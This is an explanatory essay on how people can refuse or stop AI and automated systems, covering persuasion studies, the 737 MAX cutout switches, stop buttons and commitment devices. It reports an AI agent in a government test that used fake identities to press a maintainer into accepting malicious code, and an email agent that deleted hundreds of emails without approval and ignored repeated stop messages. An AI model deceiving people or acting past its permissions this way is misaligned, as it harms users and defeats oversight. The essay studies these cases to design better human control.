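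Continuing this task hurt nobody, so giving up was a sign of boredom or low motivation rather than moral refusal. People who find a robot an uninspiring supervisor might still obey it when it orders something harmful, as people did in the shock experiment. However, the slower work suggests that people sometimes resist a machine without openly refusing. Working slowly might protect a courier whose app overworks her, but it wouldn't help if the app sent her into a burning building.

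### Being talked out of a refusal

The machines described so far only give orders. A system that also gives reasons may be harder to refuse, because the person may no longer want to refuse.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from six actors on a video call, from an AI voice that gave only its answer, or from an AI voice that added a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, these answers went against what people normally consider right. The AI that gave reasons shifted people's answers about as much as the actors did, and the AI that gave no reasons shifted them less.

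The participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from those on the form, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. People who gave in to the actors had often kept their own opinion and could have acted on it once alone, whereas those who agreed with the AI seem to have had no private objection left.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that these people had really changed their minds. That may be right, but the researchers did not record each person's opinion beforehand, so they had to infer the change from the control group. The "AI" was a set of recordings that a researcher played. Each group had only about 40 people, so the lack of a clear difference between the actors and the AI doesn't prove that they were equally influential. The work comes from a laboratory at Sberbank, a Russian bank, and needs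 repeating elsewhere.

If it holds up, it complicates one of Carey and Everitt's suggestions for supporting vigilance, which was to train systems to explain the consequences of what they propose. An honest explanation helps the person judge the proposal, but a system could also give a dishonest one and remove the doubt that would have led them to refuse.

Current AI systems are also very good at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation, moved the ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject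 did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a children's charity.

Agreeing with a policy or donating to a charity is very different from obeying a dangerous instruction, and the participants had no particular reason to be suspicious. A worker who suspects that the scheduler is trying to hurt her should be much harder to persuade. But she shouldn't have to win an argument against a system that beats champion debaters, so these results are a good reason to keep the line in the warehouse rule that says she doesn't have to answer.

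When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human writing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This suggests that a designer could partly remedy the problem by limiting how much a scheduler can send to a hesitating worker, as long as the limit is not in software that an attacker could replace. The worker can achieve the same effect without software by putting the handset down.

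### When the machine is also the manager

Unlike Milgram's volunteers, who could go home and never see the experimenter again, an employee has to come back the next day. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, shows what this difference might mean when the manager is an AI.

The shop belongs to Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in real businesses. In April 2026 it gave Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a shop and hire staff. One employee later missed the start of 17 out of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy but no longer had it in memory, and kept forgiving the lateness until Andon Labs told it to look for the policy.

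Luna then proposed a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. Luna recommended dismissal only after the company asked it to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The staff have more protection than most people managed by an AI could expect. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs formally employs everyone, guarantees their pay and would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. When it opened the shop, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though Fortune (2026) notes that it added "For now" to that promise.

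The dismissal was for lateness, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have acted much sooner, which is plausible. Nobody has reported that Luna punished anyone for refusing an instruction, so the consequences for a worker there have to be inferred. Her wages would probably be safe while she stayed, but a refusal could become part of the record on which Luna based its next recommendation. The people reviewing that recommendation might protect her, although in the one known case their prompting turned a warning into a dismissal. Luna also has a poor memory. If it gave her permission to skip an unsafe task and then lost the record, the refusal could later look like misconduct, so she would need the permission on paper.

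Staff seem to disagree about how much authority Luna has. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one called it the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Others called reporting to an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Luna had hired only a few people, so these opinions are weak evidence about AI managers in general. But a worker who doesn't respect a manager can still lose a job on its recommendation.

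A rough calculation shows how dependence discourages refusal. Let $q$ be the chance that the worker's suspicion is right, $H$ the harm to her if she follows a malicious instruction, $r$ the chance that refusing costs her the job, and $J$ what losing the job would cost her. If she considers only her own interests, she should refuse when

$$qH > rJ$$

The worker in the previous section was right in about 1.8% of her suspicions. Suppose that refusing carries a 5% chance of dismissal, which would cost her 100 days' pay. Refusing then costs her 5 days' pay on average, so she does better to obey unless the harm is worse to her than losing about 278 days' pay, more than a year's work. If legal protection and a fair employer cut the chance of dismissal to 0.1%, the threshold falls to under 6 days' pay.

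She could be brave and well informed and still obey in the first case. If the instruction would hurt somebody else, $H$ includes that harm only to the extent that she cares about it, so the threat to her job weighs even more heavily. An attacker who controls the scheduler can also raise her estimate of $r$ by sending a false message about her rating.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, one person resisted pressure from an AI agent. The agent was taking part in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer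 recognised the code as malicious and refused.

This test was unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It has not established how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but the maintainer faced real pressure either way.

Nobody has studied why this person refused when so many laboratory volunteers obeyed, so these reasons are inferences. The maintainer could inspect the code, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on what the fake identities said. They probably had time to think and didn't have to face anyone. Turning down changes is also a normal part of a maintainer's work, whereas Milgram's volunteers had to break off something they had agreed to do. The agent didn't employ the maintainer and had no job to take away, so $r$ in the calculation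 above was close to zero.

The most important difference may be that the maintainer could refuse by doing nothing, because the malicious code would have stayed out of the project until someone approved it. Whenever Milgram's volunteers stopped, the experimenter prompted them to continue, so they could not refuse quietly.

One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse. AISI credits human review and caution around AI-generated code, but says the margin between failure and success was "narrow" in several cases. The maintainer's role was also to accept or reject outside requests, and the agent was not directing their work or their body. This refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a courier or the wearer of a muscle-stimulation suit would do.

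A designer can still give a controlled person some of the same advantages. If the chemical store stays locked until the worker and the shift lead have both turned a key, a malicious scheduler has to persuade two people, and a worker who feels uneasy can refuse by not turning her key. This works for instructions that need the person's cooperation. When the system is already steering the car or contracting the person's muscles, doing nothing lets it continue, so a person who wants to refuse has to stop it.

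## Stopping the system in time

A worker can put down her handset as slowly as she likes, but a person whose car or arm is already moving has a deadline. She has to notice the problem, decide to stop and make the movement, and the system has to respond, all before the harm happens:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{move}} + t_{\text{system}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The times on the left are added together, so a faster button is little help to someone who needs ten seconds to decide. An attacker can lengthen any of these times, for example by hiding the problem or delaying the system's response. An attacker can also wait until the time before harm is short.

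### How far a car travels first

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and sounds an alarm 300 metres before a stationary lorry. At that speed, it will reach the lorry in 10 seconds. If the driver brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs $30^2/(2 \times 8) \approx 56$ metres to stop, so the driver has about 8 seconds to start braking.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers typically took 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26. The table applies these times to the lorry and adds an invented driver who takes 9 seconds.

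| Time before the driver brakes | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 seconds | 162 metres | Stops 106 metres short |
| 6.1 seconds | 117 metres | Stops 61 metres short |
| 9 seconds | 30 metres | Hits the lorry at about 74 km/h |
| 25.7 seconds | None | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h |

The slowest driver would probably have taken over sooner at the sight of a lorry. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, found that people take over faster in more urgent situations. But all of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request to take over, which an attacker would not send. The drivers on Volvo's test track got no warning and had a clear view of the obstacle for about 3 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a 3-second view would leave 1.1 seconds to start braking, less than the fastest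 driver in the simulator needed.

An average takeover time doesn't show how many drivers take over too late to avoid a crash. For example, if everyone in one group takes 7 seconds, while in another group 19 drivers in 20 take 4 seconds and the other takes 20, the second group is faster on average, at 4.8 seconds. But 1 in 20 of its drivers could hit a lorry that everyone in the first group avoids.

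Those late drivers also leave less room for mistakes at the other stages. In the earlier break-even example, a person had to stop about 91% of malicious runs. If 5% of attempts come too late, the person has to recognise the attack and decide to stop it in about 96% of cases to still stop 91% of runs. A designer should therefore start from a time limit that nearly everyone can meet. If that limit is too long, the machine has to slow down or reach a safe state without waiting for the person.

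### The cutout switches on the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had professional training, a written escape rule and a pair of switches to carry it out. Two of these aircraft still crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved an accidental fault. On each flight, a sensor on the captain's side gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the Ethiopian case, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an object, "most likely a bird", had knocked off the sensor's vane.

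The false reading activated MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with electric switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

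The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the written procedure for a "runaway stabiliser". The pilot holds the control column firmly, disengages the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on, and moves two switches to CUTOUT. This disconnects the stabiliser's motor from the automation and the pilots' electric switches. The pilot then adjusts the stabiliser by hand.

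Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure from memory. It therefore classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Official guidance supported the assumption of a quick response by instructing manufacturers to treat the extra force on the controls as brief, because the pilot would act at once to remove it.

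Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the sensor failure that caused this movement on the real flights, so the pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop without the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. On the real flights, the captain's column also shook, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to recognise the sign that called for the procedure among these warnings.

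The first of the three crews to face the fault survived. They were flying the Lion Air aircraft on the flight just before its crash, and it had the same false reading. They countered several nose-down movements with the electric switches before noticing that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, but when he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once. He turned it off again, and the crew flew the rest of the way using manual trim.

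The next crew also countered the movements but did not cut out the motor. At one point they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. They had no indication of why the problem had gone away, and it came back when they retracted the flaps. The stabiliser then moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully undo.

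By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots could have learned about MCAS from the first crash. The first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of it. He fully reversed the second, but the nose was still too low. The crew discussed the cutout switches, then used them less than a minute after the first movement. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* places this at 05:40:37, citing the cockpit voice recording.

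The cutout stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in the wrong position. It also disabled the electric switches, so the pilots had only the hand-operated trim wheel, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains. At high speed, the air can press on a badly positioned stabiliser so strongly that the wheel is very hard to turn. About half a minute after the cutout, both pilots strained at the wheel and said it was not working, according to AeroInside. They had to keep pulling the column back to hold the aircraft level.

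About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. They probably wanted to use it to correct the stabiliser, but switching it on also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again, and the aircraft dived.

The order of the steps was crucial. In a directive issued after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted that pilots could use the electric switches to relieve the force on the column before cutting out the motor, but it presented this as an option rather than a required first step. A crew who cut out the motor as soon as they recognised the problem would lose the use of the switches, their easiest way to relieve that force.

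Investigators disagreed about how far the crew were responsible. The Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had followed the procedure and that Boeing had not given pilots adequate instructions. The NTSB replied that the crew had not performed the procedures properly. It argued that if they had, the column would have stayed controllable even with the motor cut out (AIN, 2022). The French investigation bureau, BEA (2023), agreed that MCAS had contributed but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated.

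The NTSB may be right that a crew could have recovered the aircraft. If so, the written rule could work, but a designer also needs to know how often it will work for pilots dealing with several alarms at once. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots specific instructions, but not formal training. The NTSB also found that pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

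In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the board wanted Boeing to change alerts, procedures or training where necessary to reduce the harm from pilots acting differently than expected. The board also wanted better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, because existing guidance gave no clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts.

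A different switch design might also have helped. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that on the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic commands, so pilots could still use the electric motor themselves. On the MAX, either switch disconnected the motor from both the automation and the pilots. Boeing correctly pointed out that the procedure had always told pilots to use both switches, but the older design at least allowed them to stop the automation without losing the motor.

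A switch that physically disconnects the motor works well against an attacker because software can't override it. But the attacker could try to do as much damage as possible before anyone reaches for the switch, and stopping the motor would then leave that damage in place. A machine that can quickly move into a dangerous position therefore needs either limits on how far it can move or a way to move it back that still works after the motor is disconnected.

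### A stop button that needed three seconds

In August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 accelerated out of control near San Diego, California, and crashed, killing all four people in it. The driver, Mark Saylor, was an off-duty highway patrol officer. A dealer had lent him the car with a floor mat from another model, which trapped the accelerator pedal. As with the 737 MAX, the cause was a fault, and there had been a warning. A few days earlier, another customer had the same problem in the same car, managed to stop it, and told the dealer.

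The car had a start-stop button instead of a key. A quick press turned the engine off when the car was stationary, but when it was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for about three seconds. Nothing on the button explained this. Nobody knows whether Saylor tried it, but someone who pressed it once and felt no change could easily conclude that it didn't work.

At 160 km/h, a car travels more than 130 metres in the three seconds the button must be held. Drivers probably take much longer to discover that they must hold it, because they have no reason to keep pressing a button that seems to do nothing. A passenger had time to phone the emergency services before the crash, so a clearly labelled control might have helped even with the delay.

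The delay was meant to prevent an accidental press from cutting the engine on a motorway. In 2011, the US road safety agency proposed a delay of half a second instead. A designer can also guard against accidental presses with a raised collar or a cover, as long as the person can see how to get past it. The action that stops the system should be the one a frightened person tries first, and the machine should show immediately that it has registered the attempt.

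An attacker could exploit the same uncertainty. If a hijacked car showed "engine stopping" for ten seconds but kept the engine running, the driver would lose that time before trying anything else. The confirmation should therefore be something the driver can feel or hear, such as the engine losing power.

### Releasing a limb that the machine is moving

When a machine moves someone's body, harm can occur in less time than it takes to speak a command. If electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) moves a hand towards a saw blade 15 centimetres away at half a metre per second, the hand will reach the blade in 0.3 seconds. Most people need around 0.2 seconds to begin reacting to an unexpected movement. Saying "EMS stop" takes most of a second, and the software then has to process the command.

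The wearer can push back against the University of Chicago suit without using words, but only with the limb that the current is already contracting. Pushing back may work well when the stimulation is gentle, but it would suit some wearers much better than others. Mueller and colleagues point out that many systems assume a normal level of strength, sensation and mobility.

The Chicago tests with planted mistakes don't establish that people could stop a fast, harmful movement before it injured them.

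Even less is known about stopping the Human Operator prototype, since MIT Media Lab mentions no stop control. If the prototype stimulates only one arm, the wearer could perhaps pull off the electrodes with the other hand, though this would be harder if she were holding something in it.

Mueller and colleagues recommend a kill-switch for all such systems. Their paper came out of a five-day workshop in which 24 specialists collected 118 problems and grouped them into ten "grand challenges". The workshop was a good way to find out what experts worry about, but it did not test whether people can reach a switch in time.

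The devices also vary so much that one kind of switch is unlikely to suit them all. A lower-limb exoskeleton that helps a patient walk after surgery may let her fall if it suddenly loses power. Another technique disturbs the sense of balance by stimulating the inner ear with a small current. Turning off the current will not help a wearer who has already started to fall.

A wearer should be able to release any of these devices without using the limb it controls. Electric current can clamp a person's fingers around a live wire so that they can't let go, and a stimulation device could do the same to a hand holding its stop switch. A switch that stops the current when the wearer lets go could also fail in a stimulated hand, because the contraction could keep it pressed.

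Hand-held controls for industrial robots already partly solve this problem. They have an enabling switch that lets the robot move only while the operator holds it halfway in. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because some people clench their hands when frightened. On a muscle-stimulation suit, the switch should be in a hand with no electrodes and should cut the current directly. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the muscles precisely enough could keep the switch halfway in.

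Even this switch could not reliably stop the suit within the 0.3 seconds in the saw example. For a task that dangerous, the suit would need a physical limit on its movement, or the wearer should not use it near the blade.

### Stop messages that didn't stop an email agent

Sometimes a person acts quickly enough, but the system doesn't treat the action as a command to stop. This happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026 while she was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat. She was more the agent's supervisor than a person under its control, but a controlled person's stop message could fail in the same way.

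According to Yue, whose account the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction and began deleting emails.

Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued. She wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." She stopped the agent by ending its processes on the computer. The agent later wrote that it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails without approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

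OpenClaw did have a stop command. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program recognised "/stop" and the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", but only when the message contained nothing else. None of Yue's messages met that condition, so the program probably passed them to the AI model as ordinary conversation. This explanation fits what happened, but Yue did not say which version she was using.

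The developers responded quickly, and by version 2026.2.24 the program recognised all three of her messages and stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). It still required an exact match, so it would not recognise a message such as "stop deleting my emails".

Exact matching avoids false stops, such as a program halting at the word "stop" when a user asks it to book a train with one stop. But a brief halt to ask what the user meant would usually do little harm, whereas Yue lost hundreds of emails because the agent did not halt. When an agent is doing something hard to reverse, it would be sensible for it to treat almost any objection as an instruction to stop.

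A list of stop phrases also has to stay the same for people to rely on it. A later help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists many more phrases but leaves out "wait", which was one of the original six. According to the page, other messages by default guide the running task when the model next reaches a suitable point. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent. This is reasonable when the agent is cooperating, but it lets a hostile agent decide whether the process ends.

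In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that the system should have treated Yue's original limit as durable. If it had, she would not have needed to stop anything. Afterward, the agent wrote itself a "hard rule" requiring approval and promised not to repeat the mistake. But a rule in the agent's own memory is a weak safeguard if the agent can lose or change it, and an attacker who controls the agent could delete it.

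A better stop would be one that doesn't depend on the agent obeying. Email providers usually let account holders withdraw a program's access from another device, so Yue might have been able to use her phone to cut the agent off from her inbox. The user has to be able to find this setting quickly and should practise using it beforehand. Because it protects only that account, a hostile agent could still damage other accounts or files until someone cut off its access to those too or shut down the computer.

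### Temporary pauses and systems that resume by themselves

People may also hesitate to use a working stop because restarting takes time and effort. A factory worker who halts a line may have to explain the lost production, wait for a technician and restart each machine. If the danger is uncertain, she may decide to watch a little longer. In the earlier false-alarm example, stopping at every suspicion meant about 55 needless stops for each attack prevented. If each restart took an hour instead of a minute, restarting after those stops would take sixty times as long.

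*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) suggests an easier alternative, an "intervention" that temporarily changes or interrupts what the system is doing before it resumes normal work. For example, a driver could pause automatic parking while a group of children walks past. Pausing takes little thought, but more complicated interventions, such as temporarily changing the system's rules, require the person to predict the consequences.

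Temporary control is meant to let a person override a system without a costly restart or the risk of forgetting to turn it back on. Herrmann's example is the emergency braking system in lorries, which may brake unexpectedly when a car cuts in at a motorway entrance. Some drivers switch the system off there and forget to switch it on again, which leaves them unprotected. With an intervention button, the system would turn back on after a set time and signal that it had done so.

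This design is sensible for a working safety system, but hardly any direct evidence supports it. Herrmann says that complete intervention interfaces don't yet exist and that laboratory tests would be difficult, because people intervene in exceptional situations that are hard to reproduce. The argument that people avoid costly stops is plausible, but nobody has established how much sooner they would act with a pause button.

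Automatic resumption is a serious weakness if the system is hostile. The system stays active in the background during the pause, so it can observe how the person responds and change its approach afterwards. Herrmann also allows for a system that ends an intervention early if it classifies the situation as dangerous. An attacker could fake that danger to take back control.

The 737 MAX shows that automatic resumption can be dangerous even without an attacker. Much like an intervention control, the pilots' electric switches interrupted MCAS but let it restart after five seconds. Because the sensor reading was false, the second Lion Air crew had to repeat their correction more than 20 times, and each time they risked correcting too little.

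A designer can keep the advantages of a pause without letting the system restart itself. The person should be able to pause the system with one easy action, but restarting it should require a manual reset, as on an industrial emergency stop. A timer can remind them that the system is off. Where leaving it off would be dangerous, as with a lorry's emergency brakes, a separate, simpler device could provide protection in the meantime.

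The person still needs a full stop if the system keeps misbehaving after a pause. This stop should cut power or access without relying on the part they suspect. Resuming after a pause or a full stop is also risky. When the Ethiopian crew turned the motor they needed back on, MCAS was still connected to it. The restart control should let the person recover useful functions, such as the motor, while the suspect automation stays disconnected.

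## Deciding in advance or judging in the moment

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had to decide whether to reconnect a dangerous system while they were straining to keep the aircraft level. Someone on the ground could have worked out the answer months earlier, without alarms going off. But whoever writes the rule can't foresee everything that will happen in flight, and a pilot who follows it regardless may do something that anyone in the cockpit could see was wrong.

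### The case for binding oneself

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is the earlier Ulysses, because the later one is under the song's influence.

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) gives the everyday example of a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. He expects to make a choice later that he rejects now, so he removes the option in advance.

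In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), the social theorist Jon Elster lists five ways to do this: remove the tempting option, attach a penalty to it, reward the alternative, impose a delay, or avoid whatever sets off the temptation. He thinks just resolving to behave well is less likely to work. For example, counting to ten before answering an insult takes a detachment that angry people tend to lack. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, is more optimistic about resolve and argues that burdensome devices may be "needlessly roundabout" if rational people can simply decide and follow through. Resolve may be enough to refuse dessert, but a frightened person whose arm is moving by itself has little chance to decide rationally and follow through.

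The planner also has a strategic advantage. Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that a divided person typically has one "self" that plans ahead and another that thinks only about the current episode. Elster took this as a reason to side with the planner.

Schelling himself had doubts. He describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he was making this judgment with no hot iron near him. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a boy who wants to toughen himself, so he goes to bed with one blanket too few. He makes the decision while warm, then wakes up cold in the night. Planners may be calm only because somebody else will bear the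 consequences, as when a manager writes a stopping rule that will cost the workers their bonuses.

This objection is weaker for a controlled person than for Ahab, because her wishes don't change. The wearer of a muscle-stimulation suit wants to avoid injury both before and during an attack. During the attack, the system may hurry her or feed her false information, which nobody was doing beforehand, but she can also see things she could not have predicted, such as a child standing next to the saw. So the case for a rule depends mostly on how far the system can distort her judgement, and the case for discretion depends on how much she learns at the last moment that the system can't distort.

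Ulysses' rope is a bad model in one respect, because it was meant to keep him from getting free. A hijacker would want a device with a mode that ignores the wearer's requests to stop. Schelling warns that the "wrong" self may commit first. The objection that impresses him most is that employers, judges and others could coerce people into "voluntary" commitments. A delivery platform might offer better shifts to couriers who sign away their right to decline orders. A controlled person's advance commitments should therefore be able to require her to stop the control, but not to continue it.

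### What no rule foresees

A well-meant commitment can remain binding after the reason for it is gone. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a penalty if anyone catches him smoking, and who then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. He also mentions people who asked to lose their driving licences and now have to drive in an emergency. A commitment that allows for such cases needs a way out, but the person may also use it in the situation the commitment was meant for.

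The warehouse worker's rule has the same problem. It tells her to stop if the scheduler sends her into a closed area. Suppose a colleague has collapsed in the closed chemical store, and the scheduler correctly sends her to help because she is nearest. If she follows the rule, the colleague may die. If the rule makes an exception for emergencies, an attacker can get her into a closed area just by falsely reporting that a colleague has collapsed there.

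Here the designer has a better option than either of the two. The rule could require her to sound the alarm and fetch the shift lead, who has breathing equipment and can look through the window. This handles the real emergency reasonably well without sending her in alone based on the scheduler's output. But it works only because somebody thought of the case, and judgement remains useful for cases that nobody thought of.

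### Plans, enforcers and mechanisms

The weakest form of commitment is a personal if-then plan, such as "if my arm moves before the voice has finished speaking, I will pull out the connector". It is easy to make and needs nobody's permission. But the wearer may not notice the movement, or may forget the plan under stress. If the voice gives her a good reason to wait, she can also drop the plan without anyone knowing she had one.

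A rule that other people enforce is harder to drop, but the person can often persuade them to give way. According to Elster, the poet Samuel Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops, where he bought opium. When the man blocked a doorway, Coleridge told him that a shocking emergency had arisen and that his earlier instructions no longer mattered, and threatened to sue for assault.

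Enforcers may also be unsure which order counts. Mao Zedong told his staff to ignore anything he ordered after taking sleeping pills. One night, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted, and Mao said they did. Elster treats the invitation as the beginning of Chinese-American relations, so breaking the rule may have been a good decision. But the aide could not have known that from Mao's answer, because Mao would also have said yes if the pills had led him to give a foolish order.

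Elster concludes that enforcers need to be independent of the person who gave them their instructions, because that person could otherwise revoke the instructions. When the system is hostile, enforcers must also be independent of the system. For example, a shift lead who gets her own orders from the scheduler may sincerely tell the worker to go back to work.

The strongest form of deciding in advance is a mechanism that acts without anyone's decision. A dead-man's switch, for instance, brakes a train when the driver lets go of a handle or takes his foot off a pedal, and nobody can persuade it not to. However, it detects only whether the handle or pedal is held, not whether the driver is fit to drive. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the weight of the incapacitated driver's legs kept the pedal down, so the train did not brake. A mechanism also can't recognise an exception,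 so it would stop a train even inside a burning tunnel. If it runs in software that an attacker can change, the advance decision is not binding.

Elster describes an automatic mechanism with a way out, used by a clinic in Denver that treated doctors addicted to cocaine. A doctor could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to the drug use and asking it to revoke their licence. The clinic posted the letter automatically if the doctor tested positive. Doctors could withdraw from the agreement with two weeks' notice, but if they changed their minds again, the two weeks started over. Many gave notice, but none let the two weeks run out.

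The delay seems to have outlasted the craving, although doctors who signed such a letter must have been unusually determined to quit. A designer could copy this by letting people stop a system quickly but making them wait to cancel the rule for stopping it. For example, the suit's wearer could remove a trigger from her list at any time, but the change would not take effect until the next day. Someone who persuaded her to remove a trigger in the middle of a task would gain nothing until she had had a night to reconsider.

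### When a rule beats judgement

The comparison can use the same quantities as the earlier break-even calculation, in which $p$ is the chance that a run is malicious, $b$ the benefit of a sound run and $L$ the loss from a malicious run that nobody stops. Let $v_R$ and $v_J$ be the shares of malicious runs that the person stops when following the rule and when using judgement, and $f_R$ and $f_J$ the shares of sound runs they stop by mistake. If stopping itself does no harm, the rule is better when

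$$pL\,(v_R - v_J) > (1-p)\,b\,(f_R - f_J)$$

The left side is the additional harm that the rule prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost through its additional false stops.

Suppose that $p = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, that judgement stops 50% of malicious runs and 2% of sound ones, and that a crude rule stops 80% of malicious runs and 10% of sound ones. The left side is $0.01 \times 0.3 \times L = 0.003L$ and the right side is $0.99 \times 0.08 = 0.0792$, so the rule is better once $L$ exceeds about 26. A courier might reasonably follow a rule about anything that could put her in hospital and use her judgement about a wrong turning that would waste an afternoon.

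These are invented numbers, and the answer changes a great deal with some of them.

| Assumption changed | Loss above which the rule is better |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| One run in 10 is malicious | 2.4 |
| One run in 1000 is malicious | 266 |
| Rule stops 55% of malicious runs | 158 |
| Rule stops 40% of sound runs | 125 |
| Every stop does 10 units of harm | 300 |
| Rule stops fewer malicious runs than judgement, and more sound ones | Never |

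If every stop does 10 units of harm, stopping a malicious run saves only $L - 10$ units and a false stop loses 11. A rule for a moving car therefore has to be far more selective than a rule for a handset, or lead to something gentler than an immediate halt.

At $L = 1000$, the crude rule gives an expected value of about −1.1 per run, compared with −4.0 for judgement, but the system still isn't worth using.

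The person can also follow the rule and use her judgement only to add stops, as in the warehouse rule. If the rule and her judgement missed attacks independently, together they would stop 90% of malicious runs and about 12% of sound ones, and the expected value at $L = 1000$ would rise to about −0.13. In practice, the gain would be smaller because attacks that get past the rule will often look innocent to her too. This is still usually better than letting her waive the rule, because anyone who wants her to continue will concentrate on getting her to waive it.

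### Evidence from if-then plans and psychiatric directives

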